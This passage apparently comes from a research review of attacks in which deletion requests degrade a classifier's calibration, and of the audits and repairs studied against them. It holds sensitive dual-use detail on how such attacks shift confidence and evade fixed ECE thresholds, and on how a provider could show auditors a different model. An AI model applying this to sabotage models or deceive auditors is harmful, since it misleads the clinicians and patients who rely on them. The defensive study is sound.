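| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Faces | 22.92% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Loans | 2.16% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Incomes | 8.39% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |

The attack barely changed accuracy but worsened calibration every time. However, a fixed limit on overall ECE would be a poor way to detect the attack. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, the loan and income models would pass even under attack, and the other three would fail even before it. Comparing each model's ECE with its own earlier value would avoid this problem, and gaps in individual bins are easier to see than changes in overall ECE.

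In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the attack targeted 100 of the 10,000 test images. Changing the model's confidence on those images alone could change the ECE by at most 0.02, but the reported rise is 0.116. If that figure is right, the extra training must have changed the model's confidence on at least 580 images. Rabanser and colleagues observe that inputs just outside the chosen region also lose some confidence, because a network's outputs tend to vary smoothly. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that the overall ECE would detect a change confined to 100 images.

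Milder versions of the attack were harder to detect. When the target confidence on CIFAR-100 was 81% instead of about 19%, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068, compared with 0.066 before the attack. Someone who can only request deletions may not be able to shift confidence further than that, but a shift this size can still matter for cases close to a threshold.

#### How the proof works

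A dishonest provider could pass a calibration test by running a well-calibrated model for the auditor and a different one for its customers. Confidential Guardian therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about information without revealing the information.

The provider first commits to a model, so the auditor would detect any later change to its weights. For each reference case, the provider proves that this model produced the stated probabilities. It then proves which confidence bin each case belongs to, and that the gap between accuracy and confidence in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing else about its weights.

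The time and communication an audit requires depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, auditing the income model took 0.73 seconds per case, so its 9,769 reference cases would take about two hours. The much larger face model would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case. At that rate, 4,741 cases would take 18 days and 6 terabytes.

The proof can't make up for a poor reference set. When Rabanser and colleagues removed a growing share of the targeted cases from the set, the attack became harder to detect on all the data they tried. With none left, the model still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the attack also affected neighbouring cases. The method also detects poor calibration without identifying its cause, so a failed test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

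#### When the attacker is a person requesting deletion

In the deletion attack, the operator usually wants to find the damage. It can read its own model's outputs, so it doesn't need a cryptographic proof to trust them. The operator also has the old model and the list of deleted records. An outside auditor using Confidential Guardian has neither. The auditor tests a single model without knowing where to look.

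Other parts of the problem are harder because deletions give an attacker less control than a dishonest provider has. The provider trains directly on its chosen region, so the affected cases gather around one confidence level and leave an obvious gap there. With deletions, the affected cases may be spread over several bins. The attacker may also want overconfidence, which Mirage doesn't produce, although the same calibration test could detect it. Zero-knowledge proofs would be useful again if a regulator wanted evidence that an operator had tested its model honestly after unlearning.

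### Why measures of forgetting answer a different question

Most published audits of unlearning check whether the model still reflects the deleted records. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides these audits into methods that examine the model's responses and methods that examine its weights. It also cites work in which a model passed one check and failed another. A harmful batch of deletion requests would pass even a perfect check of this kind if the operator had removed the records completely.

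Many audits use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. *SMI* (2026) argues that an audit that fails to recognise a deleted record doesn't prove the model has forgotten it, because unlearning can leave the record looking unlike both training data and new data. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) aims to give users direct evidence of deletion from a language model. It found that none of eleven existing methods could provide such evidence while also forgetting well, keeping the model's performance and resisting membership inference. This evidence would assure the person who asked for deletion but wouldn't help the patient whose diagnosis depended on the deleted records.

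*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) comes closer to detecting damage, because it estimates how far unlearning differs from retraining by calculating a lower bound on epsilon. The bounds were very small for certified methods but often above 50 or 60 for uncertified ones. An epsilon of 50 would allow some outcomes to be 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as likely as under retraining, which is no protection. A bound that high should worry an operator about the approximation gap, but it can't reveal the retraining change.

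Several newer measures do use uncertainty. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, found that misclassifying a deleted image doesn't mean that the model has forgotten it. In one test, they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model to forget a random tenth of its training images. The model misclassified 192 of them, but for 112 of those the true label was still in the conformal set. They propose a measure called the Conformal Ratio:

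$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\text{coverage}}{\text{average set size}}$$

A low ratio of coverage to average set size on deleted records indicates stronger forgetting, but it can't reveal harm to other people's cases. The ratio on test data, where a higher value indicates a more useful model, might reveal it. Suppose coverage is 95% and every set contains one label. If an attack expands 100 of 10,000 sets to five labels without changing coverage, the average size rises to 1.04 and the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.913. An operator might notice that drop, but would still have to find out which patients were affected.

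*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) unlearns images by making the model less certain about them until its accuracy on them matches the original model's accuracy on images it was never trained on. To check the result without retraining, the paper averages the unlearned model's outputs on deleted images within each class and compares them with the original model's averages on unseen images. This measure has a correlation of 0.92 with a standard one that requires retraining. But it doesn't compare the two models on the same new inputs, so it can't show whether the model's confidence about an individual patient has changed.

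Some measures of successful forgetting reward results that would be unacceptable in a clinic. Alkhatib and colleagues want a model to forget a whole group of data, such as a discontinued product category, and count this as successful if the conformal sets for that group usually exclude the true label. They say they don't intend this for deleting scattered individual records. If a hospital made a model forget one type of lesion by this standard, the set of possible diagnoses for a new patient with that lesion would usually leave out the right one.

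## Can the damage be limited or repaired?

An operator can repair some of the damage, but no published remedy has been shown to stop this attack. To correct the change caused by retraining, the operator needs measured outcomes, new data or a limit on each record's influence. Qian and colleagues tested the attack against recalibration and adversarial training, but nobody appears to have tested it against the other remedies described here.

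### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence without changing the model, using cases whose correct labels are known. In principle it can undo both parts of the shift, because it compares confidence with real outcomes instead of with a retrained model. If the model is still right about a group of patients 90% of the time, the operator can justify raising its confidence on them to 90%, whatever caused the drop. The evidence comes from other people's cases, so the correction doesn't bring back the deleted records.

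The usual methods, however, apply the same correction to every input. Suppose an attack has made a two-label model underconfident on one group of patients and overconfident on another of the same size.

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence after the attack | After a new temperature | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 53% | 75% |
| Second | 60% | 90% | 67% | 75% |

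The first group needs a temperature of 0.18, which stretches the logits, and the second needs 5.4, which shrinks them. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for both, and the one that minimises the average loss is about 3.1. This helps the second group but makes the first group's confidence even less accurate. A clinic with a threshold of 0.7 would then refer everyone.

Isotonic regression can't separate the groups either. The right correction would change 60% confidence to 90% and 90% to 60%, but the isotonic curve can't slope downward, so its best fit gives both groups 75%. The overall ECE is then zero, because predictions at 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. But the clinic would accept every diagnosis in the second group, and 40% of those are wrong.

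Correcting each group separately would fix both, but the operator has to know which patients belong to which group, perhaps from an audit, and needs labelled cases from each. With 69 cases from a group where the model is right 90% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for a rough correction.

The operator also has to refit the correction after each round of deletions. Suppose the original model gave a typical case a logit of 4.4, and a temperature of 2 reduced it to 2.2, or 90% confidence, which matched the model's accuracy on such cases. Unlearning then halves all the logits but leaves the accuracy unchanged. If the operator keeps the old temperature, the logit falls to 1.1, or 75% confidence. A new temperature of 1 restores 90%. Refitting works here because every logit shrank by the same factor, whereas a targeted attack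 moves some logits much more than others.

Qian and colleagues don't say whether they refitted their calibrators after the deletions. The table gives the ECE after random deletions and after the attack. Ensemble temperature scaling is a variant of temperature scaling with a few more adjustable numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.100, 0.338 | 0.209, 0.431 | 0.191, 0.353 |
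| Temperature scaling | 0.138, 0.242 | 0.206, 0.293 | 0.199, 0.347 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.138, 0.278 | 0.212, 0.301 | 0.212, 0.345 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.097, 0.206 | 0.206, 0.282 | 0.143, 0.190 |

Temperature scaling reduced the extra damage by more than half on the two CIFAR collections but made almost no difference on ImageNet-100. Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE under attack on all three, but as the two-group example shows, a low ECE can hide errors that cancel out. This is a concern here because the figures come from a version of the attack designed to cause both overconfidence and underconfidence, which is the hardest case for a single correction.

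The figures for random deletions are also odd, because temperature scaling normally lowers the ECE but raised it on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the calibrators were poorly fitted, or the inputs used to measure the ECE differed from those used to fit them. Either way, the results show that these corrections didn't stop the attack, but they don't show how well a careful refit would work.

### Limiting what each record can change

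Conformal prediction also relies on held-back calibration cases, and some of the people in them may ask for deletion. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) describes a method that protects both the training data and the calibration cases against an attacker who adds, changes or deletes records.

One method divides the training images into separate parts, assigning each image by the sum of its pixel values, and trains one classifier on each part. Each classifier votes for one label, and a label's score is its share of the votes. Deleting a training record can change only one classifier, so it can change at most one vote on each patient's label.

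SISA also trains on separate parts, but this barely weakens the attack when the operator averages the models' probabilities. Voting discards small changes in confidence and limits the effect of a large one to one vote. An attacker can still change many votes by deleting records from many parts.

The calibration cases are divided similarly. Each part produces its own label set for a patient, and the final set includes only the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and an intended coverage of 90%, a label has to appear in at least 18. If a diagnosis appears in all 22, an attacker who deletes four calibration cases can remove it from at most four sets, so it stays in the final set, but a fifth deletion could remove it.

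The guarantee applies to each patient's set individually, unlike ordinary coverage. A set is "coverage reliable" if no attack within the stated limit can remove a label from it, and "size reliable" if no such attack can add one.

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration cases and 9,000 test cases. When they divided only the calibration data, over 93% of the prediction sets were coverage reliable against four malicious changes, and over 87% were size reliable against fifteen. Training data was much harder to protect. With 100 classifiers, just over 34% of the sets were coverage reliable against four changes. The other sets have no guarantee, though an attacker might not be able to change all of them.

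An operator can use this guarantee without knowing which deletion requests are malicious. After a batch of deletions, it can calculate whether putting any four training records back could change a patient's set. If not, no four malicious requests in the batch changed that patient's set, however many honest requests came with them. The proof requires that training on the same data always gives the same classifier, so the operator has to retrain the affected classifiers rather than adjust them approximately.

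Four records is far fewer than the 100 deletions per target that AdvUA, the earlier attack on robustness, used on the same image collection. Protecting against more deletions takes more classifiers, each trained on less data. With 100 classifiers, each already gets only about 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Scholten and Günnemann report that the loss of accuracy is worse on larger collections.

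The sets also grow, averaging 3.18 of the ten labels with 100 classifiers, compared with 0.94 when only the calibration data were divided. (An average below one means some sets were empty.) A clinician would see about three possible diagnoses where there used to be one, which is also the aim of an underconfidence attack. The operator accepts less informative answers for everyone to limit how much worse an attacker can make them.

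### Unlearning that stays closer to retraining

Dolgova and Stich propose Local Teacher Distillation to repair errors near the deleted records. Random labelling does damage there because it trains the model towards arbitrary answers. Ideally, the operator would train the model towards a retrained model's answers, but getting those would require the retraining the operator wants to avoid.

A small network, called the teacher, estimates them instead:

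1. The operator finds the retained images most similar to the deleted ones, using the original model's internal features.
2. It trains the teacher on those retained images alone.
3. It runs the teacher on the deleted images and saves the probabilities of the three likeliest labels.
4. It trains the original model further, using the right labels for the retained images and the teacher's probabilities for the deleted ones.

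In the experiment that deleted half of the training couches, this method came much closer to matching retraining than the others did. The model recognised 97.4% of the retained couches and 43.0% of the test couches, compared with 99.7% and 49.6% after retraining. The method took 227 seconds, and retraining took 1,559.

The teacher had to be trained on similar images. It then recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost the same as the retrained model's 47.4%. When it was trained on random retained images instead, it recognised 0.3%, and the final model also did worse on test couches. Dolgova and Stich also found that their model's confidence in the right label stayed close to the retrained model's, even for images very similar to the deleted ones.

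That makes it the most relevant repair for the approximation gap, but it can't correct the change that retraining itself causes. In one audit example, the attacker chose records that the prediction depended on, and the model's confidence fell to 60% after unlearning and 61% after retraining, so a perfect version of this method would recover one percentage point. Where an inaccurate unlearning method caused the fall, the repair would bring confidence back from 60% to 93%. It could also make things worse for a patient if the approximate method had done less harm than retraining would.

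In their experiments, Dolgova and Stich summarized the whole forget set with one average image representation, which suits a set of couches. An attacker with several different targets, or a batch that mixes malicious and honest requests, would produce a more varied set. For such sets, Dolgova and Stich suggest grouping the records or training several teachers, but they leave other kinds of deletion to future work.

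### Replacing the lost records

Healing, proposed by Jasiorski and colleagues, goes further by replacing deleted records with new ones. The operator keeps some real records out of training as spares. When someone asks for deletion, the operator removes their record, finds the most similar spare, and trains the model further with that spare included. In a stricter version, the operator finds a "twin" for each important record in advance.

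Adding twins of the deleted records could reduce the change caused by retraining. In the earlier example, deleting twenty benign records lowered a mole's logit from 3.0 to 0.4. If the twins have the same labels and 80% of the originals' effect, adding them would raise the logit by 2.08, to 2.48, and the confidence from 59.9% to 92.3%. This would help least with rare lesions, because they have few twins, and the people who supplied those twins may also ask for deletion.

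Jasiorski and colleagues tested healing after deleting 25 images of one class. Fisher forgetting reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 91.5% to 66.8%, and three rounds of further training with twins raised it to 91.4%, slightly above the 91.0% reached by retraining. But further training on the remaining data alone worked almost as well. After the longer training, it gave the best result in two of six comparisons, even though it had only one version, while the result with twins was the best from three or four ways of choosing them.

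In the test that removed the 25 digits with the worst logits, influence unlearning left accuracy at 11.7%. One round of training on twins, which are closely matched replacements, raised it to 74.7%, compared with 65.7% for random spare images. After five rounds, the random images did better, reaching 92.7% compared with 87.7% for twins. Much of the recovery therefore seems to come from further training, not from the close match.

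Keeping spares also lowers the model's starting accuracy. Jasiorski and colleagues set aside 30% of the training data, and their CIFAR-10 model started at 91.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the same kind of network trained on all the data. They measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether twins restore confidence on an attacker's targets.

The main objection to healing is that it may restore what the person asked to have removed. Jasiorski and colleagues call this a paradox and accept that "some properties" of the deleted record return to the model. They also describe using unlearning to satisfy formal requirements without really removing the knowledge.

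How serious this is depends on where the spare comes from. If it is another photograph of the same person's mole, healing defeats the request. If it comes from someone else who agreed to its use, the person who asked for deletion has a weaker complaint, because erasure doesn't normally stop an operator from learning similar facts from other people. But the operator still chose the spare for its resemblance to the deleted record, so the choice can reveal something about that record. It would be safer to audit the model for types of lesion on which its confidence is poor, then collect new cases of those types without consulting the deleted records.

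### Adversarial training and certified calibration

Adversarial training failed against the deletion attack in Qian and colleagues' test, but it does help when an attacker alters the input. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested 23 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained. They altered 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to raise or lower the models' confidence. After the attacks meant to raise confidence, ten of the fifteen CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models were not overconfident on average.

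Part of the reason is that most of these models were underconfident to begin with. For two labels, Ledda and colleagues derived how adversarial training lowers confidence. If *z* is the true probability of a label and β measures how far an attacker can move the model's output, training settles at

$$p = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

When the true probability is 95% and β is 0.2, the model's confidence is 77%. An attacker who wants to make the model overconfident then has to raise its confidence further. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attacker and model, so the paper presents it as a guide, not a guarantee.

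Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compared models with and without adversarial training, using a version of the ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. On ImageNet, the most damaging attack they report raised the calibration error of an ordinary model from 3.7% to 47.2%. With adversarial training, the error started at 9.0% and rose to at most 14.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained model had an error of 20.7% before any attack, higher than the ordinary model's 18.8% under attack. Adversarial training could therefore harm calibration more than the attack it was meant to protect against.

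These results don't conflict with the failure against deletions, because the two attacks change different things. In logistic regression, the logit is the product of the weights θ and the input *x*. Changing the input by δ changes the logit by the first expression below, and changing the weights by Δθ changes it by the second:

$$\theta^{\top}\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\theta^{\top}x$$

Adversarial training adjusts a model's weights to reduce how much small changes to an input affect its output. It does not limit how much the weights change when a deletion request removes training records.

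Certified calibration has the same limitation. Emde and colleagues start with a method that adds random noise to an image many times and combines the model's answers. For alterations up to a given size, this proves that the label stays the same and that the confidence stays between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The worst Brier score for *N* predictions, counting only the predicted label, is then

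$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\right)$$

In the worst case, every right prediction has the lowest confidence allowed and every wrong one has the highest. The worst ECE is harder to find, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically and call the result approximate, because the search may miss the true maximum.

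They also trained models on images altered to damage calibration. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the approximate worst-case ECE from 56.4% to 47.1% for the largest alterations they compared, which still allows confidence to be badly wrong. On ImageNet, the reduction was only one or two points.

None of these limits covers deletions, because they apply to a model whose weights don't change. If an attack has lowered the model's confidence in its classification of a mole from 95% to 60%, a new certificate could prove that the confidence will stay near 60% when the photograph changes slightly, but that confidence would still be wrong.

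The Brier formula would work for deletions, though, if the operator knew the most that deletions could move each confidence. Dividing the training data provides a simple limit. If an operator averages the probabilities from 100 classifiers trained on separate parts, four deletions can change at most four classifiers, so the average can move by at most 4 percentage points. For example, one right prediction at 95% and one wrong prediction at 60% have a Brier score of 0.18, which four deletions could raise to at most 0.21. Forty deletions could raise it to 0.60, because the right prediction could fall to 55% and the wrong one could rise to 100%. As with the conformal guarantee, the protection is useful only against an attacker who controls very few records.
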